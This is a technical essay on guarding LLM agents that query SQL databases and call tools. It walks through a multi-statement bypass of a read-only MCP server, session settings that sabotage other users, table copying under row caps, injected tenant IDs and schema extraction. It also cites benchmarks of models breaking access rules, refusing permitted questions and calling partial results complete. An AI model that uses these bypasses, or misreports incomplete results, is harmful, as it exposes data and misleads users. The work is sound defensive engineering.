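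The cause is that programs can send PostgreSQL several statements in one message, using the simple protocol described in PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*. If one of them closes the open transaction, PostgreSQL runs the rest in a new, implicit transaction with the session's default mode, which is normally read-write. The extended protocol accepts only one statement and first turns its text into a prepared statement.

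Datadog's repair sends the model's text as a prepared statement with an empty list of values, solely because a prepared statement can contain only one SQL statement. A single statement can end the transaction or attempt a write, but it can't do both. The repaired server destroys the connection after each call, which also frees the prepared statement's name for the next call, since a named prepared statement lasts until its session ends.

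The first release, on 19 November 2024, had the fault, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it independently and submitted a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released it the same day. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but the published packages still had the fault when Datadog wrote about it. The package was downloaded about 21,000 times a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Automated builds probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many databases were at risk.

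### Settings that outlast a query

A restricted role would have prevented the deletion, and Datadog Security Labs recommends one in any case. But the role would not have stopped one user's query from interfering with another's. PostgreSQL cancels any query that runs longer than the session's statement timeout, and every role can change that timeout for its own session. The server's `ROLLBACK` would normally undo the change, but Datadog's second demonstration avoided this by ending the transaction before setting the timeout to one millisecond. Later queries on the same connection failed if they took longer than that, even if they came from another user.

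By default, the pool closed a connection only after it had been idle for ten seconds, so on a busy server the setting could persist for hours. Grants can't solve this, because PostgreSQL has no way to revoke a role's right to change ordinary settings.

A session can also keep temporary tables, and some locks survive a rollback. A leftover temporary table named `orders` could do more damage than a short timeout, because PostgreSQL searches the session's temporary tables first and the next analyst could get invented figures without an error message. Revoking `PUBLIC`'s right to create temporary tables prevents that particular case.

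Closing the connection after each call removes all of this state but requires a new login for every call. PostgreSQL's `DISCARD ALL` command resets the session without a new login, but the pool must send it after every call, including failed ones.

### Read replicas

A standard PostgreSQL replica replays the changes recorded by the main server. Every transaction on it is read-only, and no statement can make one read-write while the server remains a replica. This protects the orders table even if the agent has a powerful account and a driver that accepts several statements at once. Using a replica also keeps slow analytical queries off the server that handles checkout. The data may be a few seconds old, which hardly matters for a question about last quarter.

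A replica still has some risks:

- It has the same roles and passwords as the main server, so the agent's login works there too if the network lets the agent reach it.
- If the main server fails and the replica takes its place, the agent's existing connection details point to a writable database.
- Functions that end sessions or read files still work on the replica.
- PostgreSQL's logical replication copies selected tables into an ordinary database, which accepts writes like any other.

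### The same limits in MySQL and SQLite

MySQL has grants on tables and columns. Its `START TRANSACTION READ ONLY` blocks changes to permanent tables but lets statements change rows in temporary ones. Unlike PostgreSQL's, MySQL's stored functions run with their creator's rights unless the creator chooses otherwise, but a user needs an explicit right to execute them. MySQL's separate `FILE` right lets queries read and write files on the server, so an agent shouldn't have it. A MySQL replica accepts writes until an administrator sets `read_only`, which exempts administrators, or `super_read_only`, which also blocks administrators' writes.

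SQLite is a library that works directly on a database file, with no server, roles or grants. A program can open that file in read-only mode, and no SQL run on that connection can reverse this. SQL statements can still create temporary tables and attach other database files that the program can read.

SQLite's authorizer callback gives finer control. The program registers a function, and while SQLite compiles a statement, it calls that function for each action the statement would take, such as reading the `email` column of `customers`, calling `count` or deleting from `orders`. The function can allow the action, reject the whole statement or replace a column's value with NULL. For the retailer, the function would allow `SELECT`, the granted columns and a short list of functions, and deny everything else.

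This works like a checker with a tree allowlist, except that SQLite's own parser identifies the actions, so the checker and the database can't parse the SQL differently. But the callback applies only to the connection where the program registered it. If the agent also writes Python that can access the database file, that code can open the database without the callback, so the operating system's file permissions must also block writes.

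### Two recent systems

*SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes an open-source service that uses a language model to translate questions into PostgreSQL queries and repair failed ones up to five times. Right after connecting, the service sets its database driver, psycopg 3, to read-only mode. Ijaz calls this "a hard boundary enforced by the database driver" and argues that the database will reject an `INSERT` or `DROP` even if the model writes one.

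In Datadog's case, Psycopg doesn't inspect the SQL. It adds `READ ONLY` to the `BEGIN` command it sends, as Anthropic's server did, so a lone `DROP` fails, as Ijaz expects. But Psycopg also accepts several statements in one string when the program passes no separate values, as is usual with model-written queries. A string that first ends the transaction could therefore write if the database account has write permission. Ijaz's safety measures include a row limit, separate storage for each session and a rollback after every error, but neither a restricted role nor a limit of one statement. This conclusion is based on how the driver works, not on an attack against the service. A restricted role would close the gap. Ijaz is right that the read-only setting is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt.

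*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) compares two agents that answer questions about 8.6 million Chicago crime records. The simple agent executes whatever SQL the model writes. The full agent first rejects text that contains any of five write keywords, then tries the query with `EXPLAIN`, and gives the model up to two more attempts if that fails. According to the paper, both agents log in with a read-only role, so the simple one can't modify the data either. The shortest of the four prompts contained no rule against writing, so the role was the simple agent's only protection when it used that prompt.

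If the role has no write grants and can't call a harmful function that runs with its owner's rights, this protection blocks the text that got past Anthropic's server, because starting a new transaction doesn't give the role new rights. The experiment didn't test this, since all its questions asked for information.

The full agent's dry run could be a risk if the account had more privileges. `EXPLAIN` covers only the statement that follows it, so if the driver accepts two statements in one string, the dry run executes the second one.

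### Whether a statement check is still necessary

Callahan and Vivek prefer to rely on the database because any checker may have a flaw. Extra components can also reject good questions. In Rao and colleagues' tests with four worked examples in the prompt, 91.5% of the simple agent's answers were judged correct, partly by a language model, against 87.5% of the full agent's. The full agent had a filter for irrelevant questions, which wrongly rejected the same eight of 96 questions in every run. That filter didn't look for writes, so its mistakes show only the risk of badly written rules. The validation and retries repaired all 160 queries that failed the first check.

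VMware's *Your Database Is About to Become an AI Tool. Is It Ready?* argues instead that the MCP server is the security boundary, rather than the database's access controls, and that an attack like Datadog's should never reach the database. Dan Baskette, who wrote the article, markets database products and has built an MCP server that parses each query and rejects any text with several statements. He also warns about data leaks, as HeimdaLLM's documentation does, and adds that the MCP specification doesn't cover what the server may do in the database, so the server needs its own policy.

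Yet the same article calls read-only connections "non-negotiable" at the database level and says that every other control assumes they exist. Baskette also expects a `DROP` to fail because the database user is read-only. In practice he recommends both layers, and he disagrees with Callahan and Vivek mainly about which one to call the boundary.

The database's permission checks are enough to block writes if the role owns nothing and can't execute a harmful owner-rights function. A checker adds protection when an administrator has overlooked such a function, and it can give the model a clearer error message. It is more useful for effects that grants don't control, such as changing the session's timeout. If a retailer has time for only one, it should create the restricted role.

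The table applies to PostgreSQL. The first column uses `analyst_agent` with the default rights of `PUBLIC`. The next three show each mechanism alone, with an administrator's account and a driver that accepts several statements. The last column combines the role with a read-only transaction, a one-statement limit and a new connection for each call.

| Harmful statement | `SELECT`-only role | Read-only transaction | Read-only connection | Read replica | Combination |
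|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone `DELETE` on `orders` | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| A write after a statement that ends the transaction | refuses | allows | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| A write after a statement that switches off read-only mode | refuses | allows | allows | refuses | refuses |
| A write inside an owner-rights function | allows | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
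| A changed setting that affects later calls | allows | allows | allows | allows | prevents |
| A function that ends another session | allows for sessions of the same role | allows | allows | allows on the replica | allows for sessions of the same role |
| A function that returns a file from the server's disk | refuses | allows | allows | allows for the replica's files | refuses |
| A query on the payroll table | refuses | allows | allows | allows | refuses |
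| A query that copies every order | allows | allows | allows | allows | allows |

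## Limiting how much a query reads, returns and reveals

A role that can only read, with a read-only transaction and a limit of one statement behind it, still lets the retailer's agent copy every order, because reading orders is its job. The retailer therefore has to decide how much the agent may read, and "how much" can mean three things:

- *Work* is the processor time, memory and disk access that a query costs the database.
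- *Data returned* is the number of rows and bytes that leave the database.
- *Information revealed* is what somebody can work out from the results, including from several results together.

Limiting how much a query reads, returns or reveals doesn't limit the other two. Suppose a model writes a query that counts rows but omits the condition that joins orders to customers. With 2 million orders and 40,000 customers, the query returns one row, containing the number 80 billion, but PostgreSQL has to step through every pairing of an order with a customer to get it. At an assumed 20 million pairings a second, that takes more than an hour.

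Small results can also reveal a lot. Suppose a tool only answers yes or no to whether a customer spent more than a given amount last year. Each answer can halve the possible range, so 20 answers are enough to find any amount up to about $1 million to the nearest dollar. Those 20 queries take little compute and return one short row each.

### Row caps and byte caps

The simplest row cap puts the model's query inside another one:

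```sql
SELECT * FROM ( /* the model's query */ ) AS q LIMIT 51;
```

The program shows the model 50 rows and uses the 51st only to check whether there are more. It should build the outer statement from the parse tree instead of pasting in the query's text, because a stray comment marker or bracket in that text could disable the limit.

A program can use a cursor to fetch rows in batches without changing the model's query, so it can fetch 51 rows and then close the cursor. Without a cursor, the common PostgreSQL drivers copy the entire result into the program's memory before they return the first row. If the program then keeps only 50 rows, it limits what the model reads, but the database has still sent the entire result.

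Neither method saves much work if the query sorts or aggregates, since the database must then process all the input before it can return the first row. The query that counts 80 billion pairings returns only one row, so a row cap doesn't stop it.

A row cap also fails when one row is very large. PostgreSQL's `string_agg` joins values from many rows into one text value, so a query can return the number, region and creation date of all 40,000 customers in a single row. At 30 bytes per customer, that row is 1.2 million bytes. The program therefore also needs a byte cap, perhaps 100,000 bytes per call. PostgreSQL sends each value whole, and one value can approach a gigabyte, so the outer query should also shorten long values before the server sends them. The server still has to build the full text in memory first.

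### Limits on time, memory and cost

A statement timeout limits how much work a single query can do. With a ten-second timeout, the database would stop after about 200 million of the pairings. Because model-written SQL can change that timeout, the program should also keep its own timer and cancel late queries through a second connection. Vivek recommends another timeout for sessions that leave a transaction open and idle, since they can hold locks. Ijaz acknowledges that his query service would benefit from a timeout in addition to its limit on retries.

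Ten queries that run at once can each use the full ten seconds, so the role also needs a connection limit. Memory is harder to cap because PostgreSQL's `work_mem` setting applies to each sort or hash table, one query can contain many of them, and the role can raise the setting for its session. Operations that exceed their memory limit write to temporary files. The `temp_file_limit` setting caps the disk space for those files, and an ordinary role can't change it. These limits wouldn't stop the query that counts 80 billion pairings, because the database can run it with a small table in memory and a running total.

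The program can stop that query before it starts by running `EXPLAIN` without `ANALYZE`, reading the estimated cost and number of rows for each step, and refusing the query if they exceed a threshold. For the pairings, the estimate would be close to 80 billion rows. Estimates come from statistics about the tables and can be wrong by orders of magnitude when two conditions are related, such as a region and a postcode. A timeout is still necessary for queries whose estimates are too low.

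Some cloud data warehouses charge for the bytes a query scans. Google's BigQuery lets the customer set a maximum, and a query estimated to scan more fails without running. This helps when a model omits a date filter on a table of many terabytes, where adding `LIMIT` usually doesn't reduce the charge. But the 80 billion pairings come from two small tables, so the query scans very little and passes this limit too.

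### Copying a table 50 rows at a time

Even with a cap of 50 rows per call, someone can copy all 40,000 customer records in 800 calls by sorting on the customer number and starting each call after the last number returned. At one call a second, this takes less than 14 minutes. Each query is short, uses few resources and looks like ordinary browsing.

Only a limit that counts earlier calls can prevent an agent from quickly copying a table over many queries. The program can keep running totals of rows, bytes and database time, and refuse further queries when a total reaches its quota. With a quota of 2,000 rows a day, copying the customer table takes 20 days instead of 14 minutes. The totals should belong to the logged-in person, because a per-conversation quota resets whenever that person starts a new conversation. They must be stored where the agent can't change them.

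Vivek recommends logging the exact SQL, row count and duration of every call, which would make 800 consecutive ranges easy to spot. But *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a framework for protecting private data behind natural-language database interfaces, lists a type of attack in which the user hides such queries among many harmless ones to distract the detector. A quota still works in that case, because the harmless rows count towards it too.

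The table shows how each limit would handle these three cases on its own.

| Limit | Count of 80 billion pairings | Customer table in 800 calls | Customer table joined into one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rows per call | allows | allows | allows |
| 100,000 bytes per call | allows | allows | stops |
| Ten-second timeout | stops | allows | allows |
| Temporary-file limit | allows | allows | allows |
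| Cost estimate | stops | allows | allows |
| Scanned-byte limit | allows | allows | allows |
| Daily quota of rows and bytes | allows | stops | stops if the value exceeds the byte quota |

### When the model doesn't know that rows are missing

A cap can also cause errors. Suppose the retailer's agent asks for every repeat customer who stopped buying last quarter. There are 1,900, but the program returns 50 without indicating that the list is incomplete. If the database happens to store northern customers first, the agent may wrongly report that the north lost the most customers and include a chart with the same error.

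*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool in a production research agent that returned 20 of 4,772 matching documents under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". If the agent reports that only 20 documents match, a second model that checks its answer against the tool's output can't catch the error, because the output doesn't mention the other 4,752. In 1,200 runs with three model families, repairing the wording reduced the share of unsupported claims about search coverage, result totals and estimated values by 62 to 92 percentage points. The repaired wording also included instructions for the agent, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of adding the missing facts, but a programmer can include both.

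*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, gives a similar example. An interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes them as "the records". The limit does little harm in the interface, but the agent's answer is false because it presents a partial result as complete.

For the 50 customers, a suitable notice would be: "Showing 50 rows. More rows match. The rows shown are in no particular order, so do not treat them as a sample. Use `count` or `GROUP BY` for totals." The notice gives no total because the database would have to run the whole query to count the matches, whereas a 51st row is enough to show that there are more. If a byte cap cuts a result, the program should cut between values or mark the shortened value, so that a model doesn't read 12,450 as 12. A timeout needs its own message, because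 a model might otherwise take the lack of rows to mean that nothing matched.

Many programs now save long results to a file and show the model only a preview or a pointer. This preserves the data, but the model may not read the right part of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compares pasting a long simulator report into the model's context with giving the model a table of contents, from which it chooses the lines to read. Its audit separates wrong answers where the model never saw the correct value from those where it saw the value and still answered wrongly. The model may also miss the relevant rows of a database result saved to a file, so the notice should still give the number of rows in the file.

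### Whose rows the agent may read

So far the agent has worked for the retailer's own staff. Suppose the retailer also lets 300 independent sellers trade on its website, keeps all their orders in one table, and gives each seller an agent that answers questions about sales. Each seller is then a tenant, a customer whose data is in the same tables as other customers' data. A column grant can't keep tenants' data separate, because every seller needs the same columns but different rows.

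One solution is to create a view that contains only one seller's orders, and grant access to the view but not to the table. In PostgreSQL, the view needs the `security_barrier` option. Without it, the database may run a function from the model's query on rows before the view's filter removes them, and the function could reveal those rows.

Row-level security puts the filter on the table itself:

```sql
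ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO seller_agent
  USING (seller_id = current_setting('app.seller_id')::int);
```

PostgreSQL now applies this condition wherever a query from `seller_agent` reads the orders table, including inside subqueries. If the program doesn't set `app.seller_id`, the query fails. A role without a policy gets no rows, so `analyst_agent` needs its own policy. Administrators are exempt, and so is the table's owner unless the administrator also sets `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. Functions that run with the table owner's rights share the owner's exemption, so `order_summary()` could return totals from any seller's order.

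*Extending ResourceLink* (2025), a paper on handling large datasets through MCP, suggests that if a database lacks row-level security, the server can parse the model's SQL and add the tenant's condition to it, or offer fixed web endpoints instead of SQL. Rewriting the SQL is easy to get wrong, because the server has to add the condition at every mention of the table and put brackets around the model's own conditions so that an `OR` can't let in other tenants' rows.

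All of these methods depend on knowing who is asking. The seller's number must come from the authenticated session, meaning the login that the website has already verified. If it were an argument of the tool call, the model would write it, and the model might guess the number or copy it from an instruction in a delivery note. The program should therefore handle each call as follows:

1. Read the seller's number from the verified login.
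2. Begin a transaction and set `app.seller_id` with `SET LOCAL`.
3. Run the model's query.
4. End the transaction, which also discards the setting.

Vivek says the most common mistake here is using plain `SET`. The value it sets lasts for the whole database session, which a connection pool may reuse for another seller.

In PostgreSQL, model-written SQL can change `app.seller_id` as well as the timeout, so the checker must reject calls to the function that changes settings. A stronger fix is to give each seller a separate database login and have the policy compare the row with the login name, which model-written SQL can't change.

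Among other databases, SQL Server can lock a session value until the connection closes. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a paper on separating tenants in agent systems, notes that MySQL has no row-level security and that its user variables can't be made read-only, so a substitute built from views can't guarantee that the tenant stays fixed. How well a team can protect an agent against prompt injection therefore depends partly, the paper says, on a database choice made years earlier. It says PostgreSQL offers the strong guarantee, though that guarantee holds only with a precaution like the two above.

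Like a silent cap, row-level security removes rows without notice. A seller who asks about another seller's orders gets an empty result. Ijaz's service treats an empty result as a failure and asks the model to repair the query. In his tests on 437 questions from BIRD, a collection of questions about real-world databases, between 17 and 24 answers per model were right without the repair loop and wrong with it. He attributes this to correct queries that returned no rows. A program with row-level security should tell the model that the results cover only one seller, so that the model doesn't try to repair a query that worked.

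### How well models follow access rules in a prompt

A retailer could try to avoid some of this by telling the model what each user may read. Fei and Yang (2026) tested this approach in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They took 3,160 questions about 53 databases from three existing benchmarks. For each database, they used a language model to invent plausible job roles with permissions for individual columns and operations. Four annotators reviewed the roles, and at least three had to approve each set. Pairing questions with roles produced 21,502 test cases.

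In each case, the model received the question, the table structure and the role's permissions, and had to write a query or refuse. Refusing was correct if the benchmark's reference query needed a permission the role lacked. A query counted as a violation if the model should have refused or if the query used a forbidden column or operation. The table gives violations as a share of all cases for five of the 13 models.

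| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The small Snowflake model, which is specialized for SQL, violated the rules in 65.1% of BIRD cases. About 65% of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, so the model almost never refused. Newer models may do better, but even a 2% violation rate is too high for a rule that protects payroll data.

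These rates overstate how much data would leak, because many violations used only permitted columns. GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations per run on BIRD's 1,534 questions. In about 126 of them, it answered a question it should have refused, but used only permitted columns. Column grants would block nearly all of the other 68 or so, but would let those 126 queries run. Those queries would reveal no data that the user wasn't allowed to see, but they would probably answer a different question from the one asked. The benchmark is therefore best read as a measure of how often an agent with proper grants fails or misleads its user. Fei and Yang also say that the database should keep enforcing the rules.

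Fine-tuning on one benchmark cut the violation rate of a model called Llama3-SQLCoder there from about 50% to 6%, but the training helped less than this suggests, because the model then wrongly refused permitted questions in 20% of cases. Wrong refusals also occurred without any such training. In a small trial of 298 cases with row-level rules, GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused in 9.2%.

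### Keeping the table structure secret

Another idea is to hide the forbidden tables from the model. *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (Klisura and Rios, 2024) had already shown that hidden structure is hard to keep secret in systems that show users the generated SQL but give them no direct access to the database. Klisura and Rios sent such systems random text and questions about the tables, had GPT-4 guess the structure from the replies, and used the guess to write 30 more questions. Their method recovered table names with an F1 score of up to 0.99 for general models and 0.78 for models trained specially for SQL. F1 is 1 when the guesses include every real name and no false ones. Instructions to keep the structure secret gave only limited protection.

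Those systems had the whole structure in their prompts. Fei and Yang removed the parts each role wasn't allowed to use. Violations on BIRD fell from 49.9% to 40.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 Coder but rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also named real but forbidden columns 144 times per run, up from 69, even though they were no longer in its prompt. It presumably guessed them from the question and the neighbouring columns.

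An agent with a live PostgreSQL connection doesn't need to guess table and column names, because by default every role can read them all in the system catalogs. Including less of the database structure in the prompt can still save space. But the retailer should assume that users can learn the names, and should avoid names that reveal sensitive information, such as `planned_layoffs`.

### Rules about how rows may be combined

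Some rules limit how a user may combine rows that they are otherwise allowed to read. The retailer might let sellers see average spending by region, as long as each average covers at least ten customers. Column grants can't express this rule, because a user must be allowed to read the individual values to calculate an average.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) proposes a language for such rules and a program, Passant, that enforces them. A rule specifies a source table, a condition on the source rows behind each result row, and what to do if the condition fails. Passant rewrites the query so that the database checks the condition while it calculates the result. For a simple query that groups orders by region, the retailer's rule amounts to adding `HAVING count(DISTINCT customer_id) >= 10`. Passant can also handle joins and nested aggregates, where the right place for the condition is less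 obvious.

Summers tested Passant's speed on TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries, with a rule that removed no rows. The average overhead was close to zero on five database engines, though one query had more because Passant had to replace its `EXISTS` clause with a slower join. An older method that records the source rows for every result took between 20 and 750 times longer than the plain query in its worst cases. In another test, Passant and GPT-5.2 each judged 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule about permitted status changes. Neither made a mistake, so they differed only in speed, with Passant about 100 times faster.

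The agent must not have a direct connection that bypasses Passant. Passant doesn't support queries with negation, recursion or window functions, though analysts often use negation and window functions. The surrounding program should refuse those queries. If a rule removes result rows, the program should tell the model, which may otherwise conclude, for example, that regions missing from the result had no sales.

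The more serious gap is that Passant checks each query separately. Suppose a seller asks for the total spending of all customers who registered by 1 March, and then the same total for those who registered by 2 March. Both totals cover thousands of customers and satisfy the rule. But if only one customer registered on 2 March, the difference is what that person spent. *SAFENLIDB* classifies this as aggregation inference. Fei and Yang exclude such inferences from their benchmark, and give the example of a user who can't read salaries but can calculate them from hourly wages and hours worked.

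A quota slows this down, but almost any quota allows two queries. Differential privacy does address it, by adding random noise to each answer and limiting the total precision a user can obtain, but it makes the figures inexact. Sellers may accept that for regional averages, though not for their own revenue. For the averages, the retailer could instead offer a fixed monthly report, so that sellers can't move the dividing date by one day.

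## Checking tool arguments for form, meaning and authority

Limits on queries control what leaves the database, but the agent then acts on the results through tool calls. Suppose the retailer's agent has queried the database properly and now has to send the analyst's chart to the sales director, Maria Lindqvist. The model calls `send_report` with these arguments:

```json
{
  "recipient": "m.lindqvist@courier.example",
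  "file": "reports/q3_customers.csv"
}
```

The schema requires an email address and a path in the reports folder, and the call supplies both. But the address belongs to Mark Lindqvist, who works for a courier firm, and the file is the customer list behind the chart. If the program checks only the schema, it will send him the list.

A safe call needs three properties:

- *Well-formed*: the arguments match the tool's schema.
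- *Meaningful*: each argument refers to something that exists, and to the thing the user meant.
- *Authorised*: this user may do this, to this thing, now.

A call can have any of them without the others.

| Call to `send_report` | Well-formed | Meaningful | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart to Maria Lindqvist's address | yes | yes | yes |
| The chart to "the sales director", with no address | no | yes | yes |
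| The chart to a Lindqvist in purchasing, who may see sales reports | yes | no | yes |
| The payroll file to Maria Lindqvist, as the analyst asked | yes | yes | no |
| The chart to Maria Lindqvist, before finance has released the figures | yes | yes | no |
| The customer list to Mark Lindqvist | yes | no | no |

A validator can check a call's form using only the call and the schema. The server behind the tool can check whether a file exists and whether the analyst is allowed to send it. But no server has a record of which Lindqvist the analyst meant, so programs can check only part of the meaning.

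### What a schema can check

Most tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a language for stating which fields a piece of JSON may contain. JSON is the text format in the example above. A schema for `send_report` could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": {"type": "string", "format": "email"},
    "file": {"type": "string",
             "pattern": "^reports/[a-z0-9_]+\\.(csv|png)$"}
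  },
  "required": ["recipient", "file"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The validator parses the arguments, checks each value against its type and pattern, and rejects the call if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present. Some defaults are looser than programmers expect. The schema accepts any extra field if the last line is left out, and without `^` and `$`, the pattern only has to match somewhere inside the value. Many validators also ignore `format` unless the programmer turns that check on, so "Maria" could pass as a recipient.

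The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires MCP servers to validate all tool inputs. If a value is out of range or a date has the wrong format, the server should return an error explaining the problem so the model can correct the call and retry. The server needs its own validation even if the agent's program already validates inputs, because other programs can call the same server.

### Constrained decoding

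Constrained decoding prevents a language model from writing a malformed call, while a validator rejects the call after the model has written it. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the software that picks the next token, excludes any token that could not continue a valid output.

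Suppose a tool takes a whole number of days and the user asks for 30. The model gives `30` a probability of 45%, a quotation mark 40% and `60` 15%. A quotation mark would begin a text value, which the schema forbids, so the decoder removes it. It then divides each permitted token's probability *p* by *Z*, the combined probability of all permitted tokens. Here *Z* is 0.6, so `30` rises to 75% and `60` to 25%.

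The constraint makes both the right number and the wrong number more likely. A validator would have refused 40% of the unconstrained calls, but with the constraint every call runs, and the share that runs with the wrong number rises from 15% to 25%.

In this example, an agent that retried each refused call would get the same proportions. Over a longer output, the two methods can give different proportions, because the decoder removes tokens one step at a time without checking whether the remaining tokens lead to a sensible ending.

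### What the guarantee covers

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that the strict setting guarantees that the model names a tool it was offered and that the arguments follow the schema. In its example, a booking tool needs the number of passengers, and without the strict setting the model might supply the text "two" or "2" instead of the number 2. The setting doesn't guarantee that two is the correct number of passengers.

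Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several exceptions:

- If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal may not match the schema, although the response still has the status code for success.
- If the output reaches its token limit, it stops wherever it is.
- A value from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters.
- The decoder doesn't enforce numeric ranges or text lengths. Most of Anthropic's client libraries remove these rules from the schema and put them in the field's description instead. Some of them then check the finished response against the original schema.

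OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* also lists refusals and token limits as exceptions, but it says developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. A program that follows this advice literally will sometimes receive an incomplete object.

Constrained decoding can even cause such a failure. Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who said in 2024 that a confused model can keep producing valid output without ever closing the object. The request then runs until it reaches the token limit, and the customer pays for all of it.

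Truncated output is most dangerous when a program tries to repair it. Suppose `send_report` has an optional last field, `expires`, and the output stops just before it. A lenient parser that adds the missing bracket produces a valid call, but the link to the report never expires. The program should check why the model stopped before it parses anything, and refuse the call if the model hit the token limit.

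The guarantee may also not cover every tool. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request, because complex schemas take a long time to compile, and suggests reserving the setting for tools where a violation causes real problems. A retailer with 35 tools in a request therefore still needs a validator for at least 15 of them.

### Whether format constraints make answers worse

Researchers have reported since 2024 that models answer less accurately when they must write in a fixed format. They disagree about the cause, which could be asking for the format in the prompt or removing tokens during decoding.

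In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute the accuracy lost when models produce formatted output mainly to the prompt's request for a format. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, with four output formats. Among the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

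In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and expected format stay the same. Their proof extends the calculation above to a whole answer. If the correct answer has probability *P* without constraints, its probability with them is *P* divided by the product of the *Z* values at each step. No *Z* exceeds 1, so constraints can't lower the probability. In tests on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, enforcement matched or beat unconstrained output. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters.

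The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the model has already finished the same reasoning in both cases. If the model has to reason inside the constrained format, the constraint can help or hurt, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They also count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from malformed output. Nguyen's scoring suits tool calls better, because a malformed call doesn't run. But it treats a refused call and a wrong call as equally bad, even though a wrong call to `send_report` is much worse than a refused one.

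In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made wrong calls when turning 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. When the prompt asked for JSON, all the calls matched the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced the schema, all the calls still matched, but only 48.0% were correct. In nearly all the failures, only the duration was wrong, as when a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. These results cover one small model on one task, and another small model in Ray's tests became more accurate under constraints.

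The newest evidence again suggests that the decoder causes the accuracy loss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, while only asking for JSON changed it by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. The gpt-oss-20b figure is noisy. The study recommends comparing both settings on the model that will be used.

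The four studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions. How much a constraint reduces performance depends heavily on the model. The reduction is largest in some small open models and shrinks when the model reasons before the constraint applies. None of the studies tested the largest commercial models of 2026. A retailer can let its model reason freely, constrain only the call itself, and measure how many calls are correct. Counting valid calls instead would have given 100% in both of Ray's calendar tests.

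### Checks beyond the schema

The next checks depend on facts about the retailer's business. The simplest is a list of permitted values. If `region` must be one of eight names, the check rejects any other name, though the model can still choose the wrong one of the eight. Because of the problem with capital letters, the program should ignore case when it compares the value with the list, and then use the list's spelling.

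A range sets a minimum and a maximum, such as 1 to 366 days. The program has to enforce it, since the decoder may not. A range wouldn't have caught the 180-minute meeting, because some meetings last three hours. The program could ask the user about any number that doesn't appear in the request, although it would also ask when the request says "half an hour" and the argument is 30.

Cross-field rules compare arguments with each other. For example, a start date must come before an end date, and a file with customer names may go only to an address inside the company. JSON Schema can make one field's rules depend on another field's value, but it can't test whether one date is earlier than another, so rules like that belong in ordinary code.

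The strongest of these checks is to stop accepting addresses and paths. In `send_report(recipient_id, report_id)`, the model supplies identifiers from lists that the server gave it earlier. For each call, the server does the following:

1. It takes the analyst's identity from the verified login, never from an argument.
2. It looks for the report among those the analyst may send, and for the recipient among the people the analyst may write to.
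3. It checks that this recipient may have this report and that finance has released the figures.
4. It sends the file it found itself, which also avoids having to interpret a path from the model.
5. It returns both names, as in "Sent *Repeat customers by region* to Maria Lindqvist, sales director".

Mark Lindqvist isn't on the list, so the original call fails at the second step. The third step should come immediately before sending, because permissions can change while an agent works. The identifiers should be long and random, so that a mistake in one almost certainly refers to nothing. If reports have consecutive numbers, one wrong digit refers to another real report.

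The server still can't check whether the analyst wanted this chart or last year's. The names in the last step at least let the analyst notice the mistake, and a program that shows those names before sending lets the analyst stop it.

### Commands, options and shell strings

Some tools run operating system commands, and many programs build each command as one string and pass it to a shell, an interpreter that gives special meaning to spaces, semicolons and other characters. A file called `q3 report.csv` then becomes two arguments, and text from a delivery note could become a second command. This is the same weakness as SQL injection, and the fix is also to keep code and data apart. The program passes an array, such as `["wc", "-l", "--", filename]`, directly to the operating system, and each element reaches the command as one argument, whatever characters it contains.

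An array doesn't control how the command itself reads its arguments. Many commands treat anything that begins with a dash as an option, so a file name can accidentally switch one on. The `--` in the example marks the end of the options for `wc`, which counts lines.

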